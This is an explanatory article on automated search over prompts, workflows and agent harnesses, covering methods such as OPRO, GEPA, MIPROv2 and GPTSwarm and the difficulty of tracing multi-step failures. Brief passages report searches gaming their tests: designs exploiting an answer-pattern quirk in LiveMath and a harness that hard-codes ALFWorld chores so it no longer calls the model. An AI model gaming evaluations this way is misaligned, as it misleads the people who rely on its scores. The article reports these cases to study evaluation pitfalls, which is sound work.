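# Automated search over prompts, workflows and agent designs, and the difficulty of tracing their failures

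## What is being searched, and what counts as tracing a failure?

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Many systems call such a model several times during one task. One call might write a search query, another condense the results and a third draft the answer, while ordinary program code carries text from each call to the next. Engineers have mostly built these systems by hand. Since about 2022, researchers have also been writing software that tries many versions of a system and keeps those that score best. This automated process, called *design search*, searches over the prompts, the order of steps, the teams of agents and the code around a model, usually leaving the model itself unchanged.

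When a multi-step system returns a wrong answer, people can rarely tell from the answer alone where the system went wrong. When a new version scores higher or lower than the old one, they can't tell from the two scores which of the differences between the versions mattered. Hand-built systems have both problems too, but a search can produce dozens of versions in a few hours without anyone reading them.

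### One system, step by step

A system that answers questions from an online encyclopedia might be asked how many people lived in 2011 in the archipelago that contains a certain small parish. The system writes a search query, summarizes the articles it finds, writes a second query for whatever is still missing, and answers. In a good run, the first search finds the article on the parish, the summary includes the fact that the parish is in Madeira, the second query is for Madeira's population in 2011, and the last step extracts the figure. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) experimented with a very similar system that uses the user's own question as the first query. The Madeira example comes from one of their prompts.

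Each exchange with the model is a *model call*. The text that goes in is the *prompt*, which contains instructions, the material for the case at hand and sometimes a few worked examples. All four steps can use the same model with the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. The prompt makes one step a summarizer and another a query writer. The same prompt can produce different replies because the software usually picks each word partly by chance. A *tool* is a program that the system can call on the model's behalf, such as the search engine here.

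In the broad sense common in this research, an *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, acting over one or more steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system with a fixed path through the code a *workflow*. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) uses *workflow* for both, defining it as an arrangement of model calls, tool calls and control logic that turns a task into an answer. This broader sense suits design search better, since a search may well turn a fixed path into a flexible one. The *topology* of a workflow is the pattern of which steps or agents pass information to which others. In the example, it is little more than a chain.

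The *harness* is all the software around a fixed model. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* lists instructions, tools, routing, output requirements and validation checks; memory is also part of the harness. The choice of harness can greatly affect performance. In *HarnessFlow*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, inside five hand-built harnesses on WebShop, a simulated online store. With the same tools and the same limits per task, the average score ranged from 47.8 to 66.2 out of 100.

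A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool results in one run. Some papers call it a transcript or a trajectory. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) prints a trace from a similar system. It starts with a claim to verify about the producer of a detective series, identified only by one of its actors and her role. The first step's record contains that claim, an empty list of known facts and the search results, which supply the title, *Mannix*. Each step in that system has its own prompt and receives only what the code passes to it. This matters for diagnosis because if the summarizer in the Madeira example leaves out the word "Madeira", and the code passes on only the summary, the later steps cannot get the word from the original article.

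A trace also shows only one path through a design. If the code contains the rule "when the search returns nothing, try once more", only some runs will include the extra step. Yue and colleagues therefore distinguish between the reusable template, the structure used in a particular run, and that run's trace.

### What a search can change

The example allows changes at several levels, from a few words in one prompt to the entire program.

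| What varies | A possible change in the example |
|---|---|
| Wording of one prompt | Tell the second query writer to look for the wider region instead of rephrasing the question |
| Examples inside a prompt | Add two solved cases, each with a question, a summary and a good second query |
| Order of steps | Check after the first summary whether the answer is already there, and skip the second search if so |
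| Number of agents | Let three agents search separately and a fourth reconcile what they find |
| The whole program | Rewrite the code so that it keeps notes across searches, ranks articles differently and decides for itself when to stop |

Even the narrowest of these allows large changes. In Agrawal and colleagues' system, the prompt for the second query began as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Their automated search turned it into several hundred words of advice, including an explanation that the first search often covers only one entity, a warning against paraphrasing the original question, and the Madeira case as an example of aiming at the wider region.

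Madžar and Mekterović (2026), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, order the possible search targets from a single prompt to arbitrary program code. Code can express every design that the simpler targets can, and many more, but the search space is much larger and testing takes more resources. Searching over prompts alone takes fewer resources, but it cannot add a step that the workflow lacks.

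The levels also interact. A change in topology alters what information each prompt receives, and a good prompt can make up for a poor arrangement of steps, as Yue and colleagues point out. A second-query prompt that works well with long summaries may do badly once another edit has shortened them. So the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the design, and an edit that failed in one version may be worth retrying in a later one.

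People automate this work mainly because designing by hand is slow and tries few of the possible designs. According to *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), engineers read failed runs, adjust rules of thumb and test a small number of designs. Ten possible wordings for each of the four prompts make 10,000 combinations, even with the order of the steps fixed. Hong and colleagues add that a hand-made design is hard to reuse on a different kind of task, so much of the work has to be redone.

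### The search loop

The methods differ in how they pick their next attempt, but nearly all of them run the same loop, which *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out in a general form. The loop starts from an ordinary design. A language model, the *proposer*, looks at what earlier designs did and writes one or more new ones. (Other papers call it a meta-agent, an optimizer or a reflector.) The system then attempts a set of tasks under each new design, and a *scorer* grades the runs. For the encyclopedia system, the scorer might compare the answer with a known correct one; other tasks need software tests or a second model as judge. The system adds the designs, scores and traces to a record that the proposer uses in the next round. When the budget runs out, the loop returns the design with the best score.

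The goal, as Lee and colleagues define it, is to find the harness $H$ for which the following quantity is largest:

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid x,\,H,\,M}\big[\,r\,\big]\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is a task drawn from some population of tasks, $\tau$ is the trace produced when the model works on that task inside harness $H$, and $r$ is the score. $J(H)$ is the harness's expected score, averaged over both the choice of task and the variation in the model's responses to it. The maximization varies only $H$ and keeps $M$ fixed. When cost matters, Yue and colleagues replace the score with $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is quality, $C$ is cost and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost.

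Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so a search estimates it by averaging over a limited number of tasks and runs. One run per task gives an unreliable estimate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. Papers report the second, more generous kind of figure as *pass@k*, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 is plain average accuracy. We learn very little about two designs by comparing one's pass@1 score with the other's pass@3 score.

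Repetition takes a lot of computation, though. Hong and colleagues allowed 15 new designs per benchmark and ran each design five times on every task in their search set. With 100 tasks, a single search takes 7,500 complete runs, each with many model calls. Most of the practical differences between search methods are in how they allocate a limited number of runs.

### Why some tasks must stay out of the search

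A search that picks the highest of many scores will pick a lucky one. Suppose it produces 20 designs, each of which would solve 60% of all tasks, as would the design it began with, and tests each on 100 tasks. Luck typically moves each score by about 5 points either way (the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}$, or 4.9 points). The best of the 20 scores will average about 69% if the designs' luck is independent. In practice, designs tested on the same tasks share some of their luck, so the inflation is usually smaller. The winner is still no better than the design the search began with, and testing it on fresh tasks would show that.

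Careful experimenters divide their tasks into three sets. *Search tasks* provide the traces and scores that the proposer works from. *Validation tasks* are for choosing among candidate designs, and the proposer cannot read them. *Held-out tasks* are used only for the final measurement. They are necessary even when there are validation tasks, because the winner's validation score is the highest of many and therefore probably too high.

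Papers differ in how they divide their tasks and what they call each set. For their question-answering system, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 tasks for search, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. Hong and colleagues used what they call validation tasks both to produce traces for the proposer and to make the final choice, and kept a separate test set unseen. Lee and colleagues kept separate test tasks in two of their three experiments. In the other, they searched and measured on the same 89 tasks, a benchmark of hard command-line problems called TerminalBench-2. They argue that the benchmark is too small and too expensive to split, and they checked the resulting code for text copied from particular tasks. This is a reasonable way to compete on those 89 tasks, but it gives little idea of how the design would do on new ones.

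A proposer that reads traces can also pick up quirks of the test itself, which is a bigger worry than luck. Ding and colleagues found an example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was the remark that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times, and three different search methods produced designs that used this pattern. The held-out questions did not reveal the problem because the remark appears in them too. One design, built around a very small model, correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with the remark but only 22 of the 71 without it. Its overall held-out accuracy of 60% would look respectable to anyone who did not know about the remark. Keeping the search and held-out questions separate is therefore necessary, but it protects only against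 quirks that the two sets do not share.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the encyclopedia system's first search finds the right article, which mentions Madeira, but the summary gives the parish's population and leaves Madeira out. The second query is for the parish's population again, and the last step reports that number as the answer. Any of three steps could be blamed for the failure. The summarizer dropped the key fact, the query writer didn't ask for the archipelago that the question was plainly about, and the answering step gave a figure for the wrong place.

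Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the term *failure attribution* for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The responsible step is called the *decisive step*, though definitions differ. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, defines it as the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed. A person can read a four-step trace in full and argue about which step was responsible. But traces of dozens or even hundreds of steps are fairly common, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and a single early decision may cause the failure.

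A separate question is which change to the design made the system better or worse. Suppose a search rewrites the second-query prompt and adds a check before the answer, and the system then solves 66 of 100 held-out tasks instead of 60. No single trace can show which edit caused the improvement. Finding out requires running four designs on the same tasks, preferably several times: the old one, one with only the new prompt, one with only the check, and one with both. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, extra computation and extra chances to repair a mistake can all raise the success rate, so even this comparison needs careful interpretation. A check that solves six more tasks by doubling the number of model calls is a different sort of improvement from a better prompt that uses the same amount of computation as before.

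This question arises even when no run fails. In one search that Ding and colleagues examined, on household chores in a simulated home called ALFWorld, success on the search tasks went from zero to 100%. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and no longer called the language model, because the proposer had written fixed rules for the chores. There were no failed traces left to inspect, but it would have been wrong to take the score as a sign of a more capable agent.

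The answers can also conflict. A net gain of six tasks might consist of twelve newly solved and six newly lost. In one of the lost tasks, the trace may show a plain mistake in the answering step, even though the new wording of the second query caused it. A run may also fail by chance alone, with the same design succeeding on the next attempt. The failure can then be traced to a step, but the design may not need repair.

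Design search tends to conflate improving a system with diagnosing its failures. In the method of Agrawal and colleagues, the proposer reads traces, judges which parts of a prompt led to success or failure, and rewrites the prompt. The loop keeps the edit if the score improves. A better score is some evidence that the edit helped on those tasks, but much weaker evidence that the proposer found the real fault, because a new prompt can help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

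People repairing a system have to guess at the cause of a failure if they can't locate the fault. Anthropic describes teams that wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has got worse, with no way to tell a real decline from noise. Scores can also misrepresent what happened. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had planned for, but the scorer marked the run as a failure. Evaluators need the trace to sort out such cases. To decide whether a system cheated, they also need the full instructions and constraints it worked under, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

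People who rely on a system usually hold none of these records, so after an accident they depend on whatever the developer or operator kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component so investigators can work out how each one contributed. These logs may contain personal information, so the paper suggests using redacted versions in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones when a case merits it.

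## How does software search for better prompts?

The earliest search methods changed the wording of a single prompt and left the rest of the system alone. With only one prompt, nobody has to work out which step caused a failure. The designer of the search only has to decide where new wordings come from and how to choose among them.

### Learning from scores

The simplest approach is to generate many prompts and keep the best one. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, called their version APE, for Automatic Prompt Engineer. The software shows a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it guess the instruction that connects them. After collecting many guesses, it runs each on a small sample of tasks, drops the weak ones and spends further runs only on the survivors. On 24 short language tasks, with OpenAI's InstructGPT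 following the instructions, APE's typical score was 0.81, against 0.75 for instructions written by people. (Both figures are means that leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.)

APE doesn't learn from its attempts. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a second stage, in which the model paraphrased the best instructions, without any information about how well earlier wordings had scored, and the software tested the new versions. The top score barely changed, so they left the stage out of the standard method.

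*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method in which a language model writes new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. Its prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, along with three sample tasks and a request for a new instruction with a higher score. Each step produces eight new instructions, which the software scores and adds to the record. On grade-school math problems, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model under test, the search started from "Let's solve the problem." That instruction led to correct answers on 60.8% of the test problems. Accuracy rose to 80.2% with an instruction the search eventually found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

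The history of scores seems to have mattered. When the same proposer wrote 50 instructions at once, none of them beat the starting instruction. When it could see the history, it found an instruction that scored 76.3% on the test problems within five steps of eight instructions each.

A list of scores shows which wordings worked but not why, so the proposer has to guess at a pattern, and there may be no sensible one. In the same experiments, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. An instruction combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored only 49.4%. The search also uses a lot of computation. At the default setting of 200 steps, with about 260 training problems per instruction, it makes roughly 400,000 calls to the model under test.

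In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried showing the proposer some of the tasks that the current prompt got wrong, and the results were about the same as with randomly chosen tasks. They concluded that error cases alone did not give the proposer enough information about the cause of the mistakes. But later methods with stronger models have relied heavily on analyzing failures.

### Written criticism

Four months before OPRO appeared, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) split the proposer's work into two steps in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. In their method, ProTeGi, a language model first reads the current prompt and a few of the errors it produced, then describes what is wrong with the prompt. A second call rewrites the prompt to fix those problems. They call the written criticism a *textual gradient*, by analogy with neural network training, where a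 gradient is a set of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. By contrast, they describe APE's search as directionless.

In each step of ProTeGi, the software runs a prompt on 64 examples and puts the errors into groups of four. For each group, a language model writes four criticisms of the prompt, turns each criticism into an edited prompt, and paraphrases each edit twice. This produces too many prompts to test thoroughly, so the software treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to find the best ones in as few tries as possible. In one variant, it tests all the prompts on a few examples, drops the worst, tests the rest on more examples, and repeats. It carries the best four prompts into the next step, a method called *beam search*.

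On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and fake news, the method outperformed the original prompts by 15.3% on average and an APE-style search by 3.9%. But the reported score is the highest test score among the final set of prompts, so part of the gain over the single original prompt is probably luck from picking the best of several.

ProTeGi finds fault with the prompt because it instructs a model to look for faults there. Another method, PE2, uses a similar instruction, quoted in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024): "Give a reason why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong." A model will nearly always produce a criticism in reply, even when the actual cause is a wrong label in the data or a fact that the model under test does not know. The search checks only whether the rewritten prompt scores better, not whether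 the criticism is correct.

When a system has several steps, the criticism also has to reach the right one. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, pass it backward through the system one step at a time. Suppose the encyclopedia system gives the population of the parish instead of the archipelago. One model call criticizes the answer. Another reads the criticism along with the second summary, from which the system wrote the answer, and advises on how to improve the summary. Further calls do the same for the second query and then for the prompt that produced it. In their notation, if $v$ is any text in the system and $\mathcal{L}$ is the final evaluation, the criticism of $v$ is

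$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w} \nabla\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right),$$

where $w$ runs over every text that the system produced directly from $v$. Despite the symbols, there is no calculus here. $\nabla$ stands for a call to a language model that receives $v$, $w$ and the existing criticism of $w$, and replies with advice on changing $v$. The union sign means that the software collects all the advice. A last call rewrites the prompt accordingly. The title of *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) is itself an objection to the comparison.

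TextGrad assigns blame to particular modules (a *module* is a step with its own prompt) through a series of guesses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that the method assumes models can reason about the individual parts of a system. The procedure does not test the guesses by changing the second query, rerunning the later steps and checking whether the answer comes out right. An early misreading can therefore direct the criticism at the wrong module, and every later call builds on that error.

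TextGrad's formula also has a gap. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) shows that when a step has several inputs, the feedback on one takes no account of the others. If the answering step reads two summaries, TextGrad might suggest adding a fact to the second that the first already contains. In one of its successes, TextGrad raised the accuracy of a prompt for adding up quantities from 77.8% to 91.9%, but that result doesn't test any of this because only one prompt could be at fault.

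### Populations of prompts

A search that repeatedly edits a single prompt can get stuck on a wording that no small edit improves. Evolutionary methods instead keep a population of prompts. In the basic version of EvoPrompt, a language model combines two existing prompts into a new one and then alters the result. A more elaborate version first has the model identify where the two prompts differ. Promptbreeder uses the same operations and also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to change prompts.

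These methods keep a prompt because it scored well, without diagnosing why, so its descendants inherit good and bad phrases alike. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, both versions of EvoPrompt made performance on the math problems worse when they started from two generic instructions. The proposer was given neither sample tasks nor scores, so it had little information about what the prompts were for. With better starting prompts and a different task, the more elaborate version did find improvements. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, from starting points that suited theirs, but the results do suggest that a population needs to contain something useful at the start.

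### Several prompts and only one score

The methods described so far, apart from TextGrad, treat the prompt as one block of text. To search over a system with several prompts, software must first separate the wording from the rest of the program. DSPy, a programming framework, makes this separation. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each module and writes the order of steps as ordinary code. For example, a module might take a question and a summary and return a query. The one-line prompt that the encyclopedia system started with for its second query is such a declaration turned into a sentence. An optimizer can replace that sentence without changing the code.

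Agrawal and colleagues write such a system as $\Phi = (M, C, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$. $M$ is the list of modules, $C$ is the code that controls when each one runs, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the forms of the system's input and output. Each module has its own prompt $\pi_i$ and model weights $\theta_i$. Prompt search varies all the $\pi_i$ and keeps everything else fixed.

Most tasks provide a score only for the final answer, so a good summary followed by a bad query counts as a failure for both. MIPRO deals with this statistically. Its second version, MIPROv2, starts by running the program on training tasks and saving the successful runs. Each module's input and output in a successful run become a worked example for that module's prompt. A language model also writes several candidate instructions for each module. Agrawal and colleagues used 18 candidate instructions and 18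 sets of examples per module, which makes about 11 billion combinations for a system with four prompts.

There are too many combinations to run them all, so MIPROv2 builds a *surrogate model*, a quick statistical model that predicts which ones are worth running. It divides the combinations tried so far into better and worse groups, estimates how common each choice is in each group, and favors choices that are common in the better group and rare in the worse. If instruction 7 for the second-query writer occurs in six of the ten best combinations but only three of the other thirty, later proposals will use it more often. The software runs these proposals, updates its estimates with the new scores, and validates the most promising combinations at the end.

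A module's wording thus gets credit for appearing in systems that did well. This has an advantage over written criticism because it needs no theory about why a run failed. But the software tries so few of the possible combinations that some associations are bound to be accidental, and an instruction may look good only because it appeared alongside good examples. The worked examples have a similar weakness, since a clumsy summary in a run that succeeded anyway will still become a model for future summaries. The software tests the winning combination only as a whole, so it doesn't measure what each module contributed.

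### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism, a population of candidates and separate prompts for each module. Each *candidate* is a complete set of prompts for the system. In each round, the software picks one candidate and one of its modules, then runs the candidate on three search tasks. It keeps the traces and collects text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages or a list of requirements that the answer failed to meet. The proposer reads the module's current prompt, its part of the traces and the scorer's comments, then writes a new prompt. The software reruns the same three tasks with only that prompt changed. If the score rises, the software adds the new candidate to the pool and tests it on all the validation tasks. Otherwise, it discards the candidate.

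The proposer's instructions also tell it to copy into the new prompt any specialized facts about the task that it finds in the traces, because they may not be available later. This explains why a general-purpose prompt for writing search queries mentions the archipelago of Madeira.

GEPA chooses which module to edit by rotation, so the proposer may rewrite the query writer's prompt even when the summarizer caused the failure. The proposer's diagnosis of what went wrong within a module is a guess, as in ProTeGi, though a better informed one.

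In some of the experiments, the guess was very well informed. For the encyclopedia questions, the scorer's comments used the benchmark's answer key to list the relevant articles that the system still had to find at each stage. A proposer given the article that the second query should have found hardly needs to work out where the run went wrong, but few real tasks come with such an answer key.

Changing one module at a time makes the before-and-after comparison cleaner than any in MIPRO, but three tasks are very few. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard, the old prompt solves 60% of them, and it has failed at least one of the three. If the runs are independent, a rewrite that makes no difference will still beat the old score 43% of the time, while one that raises the success rate to 70% will beat it only 56% of the time. The small test therefore mostly filters out prompts that do clear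 damage, and the validation tasks have to show which of the remaining prompts are better.

An edit can have a large effect even when there is no sensible reason for it. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that made the system fail even though they gave it the information it needed. The search found an instruction containing irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This instruction cut the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on competition math from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

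### Why a lower-scoring prompt may be worth keeping

GEPA's other main idea is its rule for choosing which candidate to edit next. It records every candidate's score on every validation task and finds the best score for each task. Here is an example with three prompts and four tasks, with scores between 0 and 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.65 |
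| Prompt B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.50 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.575 |

A search that always edits the prompt with the best average would edit only A. But B is far better on task 4, perhaps because it contains advice that A lacks about finding the album a song belongs to. If the software threw B away, the proposer would have to rediscover that advice.

The rule first collects every prompt that has the best score on at least one task. A leads on tasks 1 and 2, A and C tie on task 3, and B leads on task 4, so all three qualify. It then removes any prompt that another one *dominates* by being at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so the rule removes C, even though C's average is higher than B's. A and B remain and form the *Pareto front*. GEPA picks between them at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the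 best score. A has the best score on three tasks and B on one, so A has a 75% chance of being edited next and B has 25%. When the budget runs out, GEPA still returns the candidate with the best average, which at this point would be A.

This per-task rule accounted for about half of GEPA's improvement in a test on four benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues changed only how GEPA chose candidates, and kept its method of reading traces and rewriting prompts. The per-task rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the top scorer and 5.1 for a beam of four.

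GEPA can also merge two candidates. Suppose that, in two lines of descent from the same ancestor, one has a new prompt for the summarizer and the other has a new prompt for the query writer. The software can build a candidate with both new prompts. If both lines have rewritten the same module, it takes the version from the line with the higher score. Merging relies on improvements to different modules adding up, which they may not, because the query writer's new prompt hasn't been tested with the new summarizer's summaries. With GPT-4.1 Mini, another small OpenAI model, merging raised the average score by about one point. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it lowered the average by about 2.5 points.

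### Reported gains and run counts

The comparison that drew most attention to GEPA was with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. Agrawal and colleagues obtained these held-out scores, in percent, with Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
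|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| IFBench (keeping to constraints on the answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| HoVer (finding the articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
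| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

GEPA's largest gains are on HotpotQA and HoVer, the two benchmarks where the scorer's comments listed the missing articles. GRPO, which learns from numerical scores alone, could not use that information. On competition math, where the system is a single prompt and the model mainly needs to reason better, GRPO scored higher than GEPA.

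The paper's headline figure is that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure compares the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt with all 24,000 runs of GRPO's training. But nobody could have known at run 678 that the search would find nothing better. The whole search took 3,593 runs, about a seventh of GRPO's total. Across the six benchmarks, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO, which is still a large saving when runs are slow or expensive.

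GEPA and MIPROv2 had more similar budgets, within about 10% of each other on each benchmark. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the average rose from 53.0% with the original prompts to 58.7% with MIPROv2 and 65.2% with GEPA. TextGrad reached 59.1%. It also received the scorer's comments, although it couldn't take them module by module as GEPA does, so receiving more text doesn't fully explain GEPA's lead. GEPA's prompts also worked surprisingly well on another model. A set it wrote using only Qwen3 8B scored 62.0% on GPT-4.1 Mini, higher than TextGrad or MIPROv2 scored when they searched with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

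### Spending the runs

GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. By the time it had found its best prompts, it had done only 79 to 737 runs on search tasks, which are the runs the proposer can read. Every accepted edit is tested on the whole validation set, so a benchmark with 300 validation tasks requires 300 runs for each new candidate, even an unpromising one.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, postpone full validation until the search has stopped writing prompts. The software runs each selected prompt on 15 training questions and forms five groups of three from the results, each with at least one wrong answer. The proposer writes a new prompt for each group, and these calls can run in parallel. A new prompt joins the pool if it beats its parent's saved score on the three questions in its group, and it can have descendants without being run on the full validation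 set. When the pool reaches 100 prompts, the search stops writing new ones and runs 20 from the pool on the full validation set.

They compared this with a GEPA search that had 30 full validations, on five benchmarks and two small models. With Qwen3.5-9B, the original prompts averaged 41.4% and GEPA's averaged 43.0%. The average was 45.2% when the software chose prompts for validation mostly at random, and 45.7% when a small neural network chose them by predicted score and novelty. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were closer together: 19.4% for the original prompts, 21.3% for GEPA, 22.0% for mostly random choice and 22.8% for the neural network. MIPROv2 averaged 22.6% on that model, higher than all but the neural network.

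On benchmarks with 300 validation tasks, 20 full validations take 6,000 runs and 30 take 9,000. But building a pool of 100 prompts also takes runs, and Zhou and Cheng did not match the total budgets, so the scores don't show which method is more efficient overall. When both methods had 20 full validations, the new one finished sooner in eight of ten cases. The neural network was not clearly better than random choice, since each did better in five of the ten comparisons. This suggests that having a large and varied pool helped more than picking from it cleverly.

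The large average gains reported in GEPA's original paper do not carry over to every setting. In this comparison, GEPA beat the original prompt in only five of ten cases. Lack of validation can't easily explain this, because GEPA's original HotpotQA search used 6,871 runs, enough for at most 22 full passes through its 300 validation tasks. The new experiments did use different models, and two of the five benchmarks were not in the original paper.

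Another way to save runs is to be more careful about which scores to believe. *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simple argument for keeping the best candidate. Suppose scores are noise-free and range from 0 to $B$, and each edit has probability $\delta$ of improving on its parent by more than $\gamma$. A search that always edits its latest version can lose all its progress to one bad edit. In the worst case it needs about $B/\gamma$ successes in a row, and the expected number of edits grows like $(1/\delta)^{B/\gamma}$. A search that always edits the best version so far needs only about $B/(\gamma\delta)$ edits. If half of all edits succeed and ten successes are needed, the first search takes a thousand edits or more in the worst case, while the second takes about 20.

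When scores are noisy, though, the search cannot reliably identify the best version. Ren and colleagues point out that GEPA scores each candidate on the validation tasks once and does not update that record when later runs bring new evidence. In the small example above, prompt B could owe its place on the front to one lucky run on task 4. POLCA instead repeatedly reruns the candidates with the highest averages on fresh samples of tasks and updates those averages, so a lucky prompt's average falls as results accumulate. To avoid testing near-duplicates, POLCA also rejects any new prompt whose meaning is too close to that of an existing one. It measures closeness by turning each prompt into a list of numbers and computing the distance between the lists.

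One test of POLCA searched for a better prompt using ten tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. On those ten tasks, the success rate rose from 34.8% with the original prompt to 57.5% with POLCA and 55.7% with GEPA. On the 105 tasks not used in the search, the gains were only about three points, from 39.2% to 42.5% with POLCA and 41.7% with GEPA. Repeated testing gives a better estimate of how a prompt performs on the search tasks, but ten tasks are too few to represent the requests customers will make.

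## How does software search for workflows, agent teams and whole agent programs?

Prompt search cannot add steps to a workflow, so since 2024 researchers have built searches that can also add and rearrange steps. Such a search could add a third lookup to the encyclopedia system, or a step that compares two draft answers. Each method writes candidate designs in a particular form, such as a list of connections, a stack of ready-made blocks or a program, and that form limits which designs the method can find.

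### Adjusting the connections in a graph

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a multi-agent system as a graph. Each *node* performs one operation, such as a model call or a web search, and each *edge* carries the output of one node to another. Each agent is a small graph, and edges between agents join them into a larger one. The search keeps the agents fixed and looks for the best edges between them. Even thirty possible edges allow about a billion combinations.

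GPTSwarm therefore gives each possible edge a probability $\theta_i$. To build a graph, the software goes through the edges in turn and includes each with its own probability, unless the edge would close a loop. It builds $M$ graphs this way, runs and scores them, and updates all the probabilities with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(G_j)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_j).$$

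Here $u(G_j)$ is the score of graph $j$, $p_\theta(G_j)$ is the probability of drawing that graph, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a single edge, ignoring the ban on loops, the update on average moves $\theta_i$ by $\eta$ times the difference between the mean score of graphs with the edge and the mean score of graphs without it. If graphs with the edge average 0.6 and the others average 0.5, the edge becomes more likely. Since the other edges vary at random, this amounts to a small randomized experiment on every edge.

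The experiments are very small, though. In a test on miniature crosswords, the search joined three agents with different solving strategies, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each edge started with a 10% probability of being included, and the search drew 20 graphs per round, so a typical edge appeared in only about two of them, and the probabilities fluctuated for the first six rounds. After ten rounds, the share of words filled in correctly had risen from 46.5% to 57.5%. Graphs with the same number of edges, placed at random, scored 51.0%. The 6.5-point difference between the optimized and random graphs is about as large as its standard error, so part of the gain may come from having more edges. The search and the final measurement also used the same 20 puzzles.

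The method did better at cutting off harmful agents. Zhuge and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary agents and agents told to give wrong answers, and let them vote on multiple-choice questions. The search brought the group's score back up to that of one ordinary agent. The group exceeded that score only after they gave seven agents different roles, and then by about two points.

GPTSwarm can also improve the prompt at each node, in a separate procedure. The edge search in the released code adjusts only the one set of probabilities and never removes an agent, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Because the graphs have no loops, no setting of the edges can represent an instruction to keep searching until the population figure is found.

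### Writing agents as code

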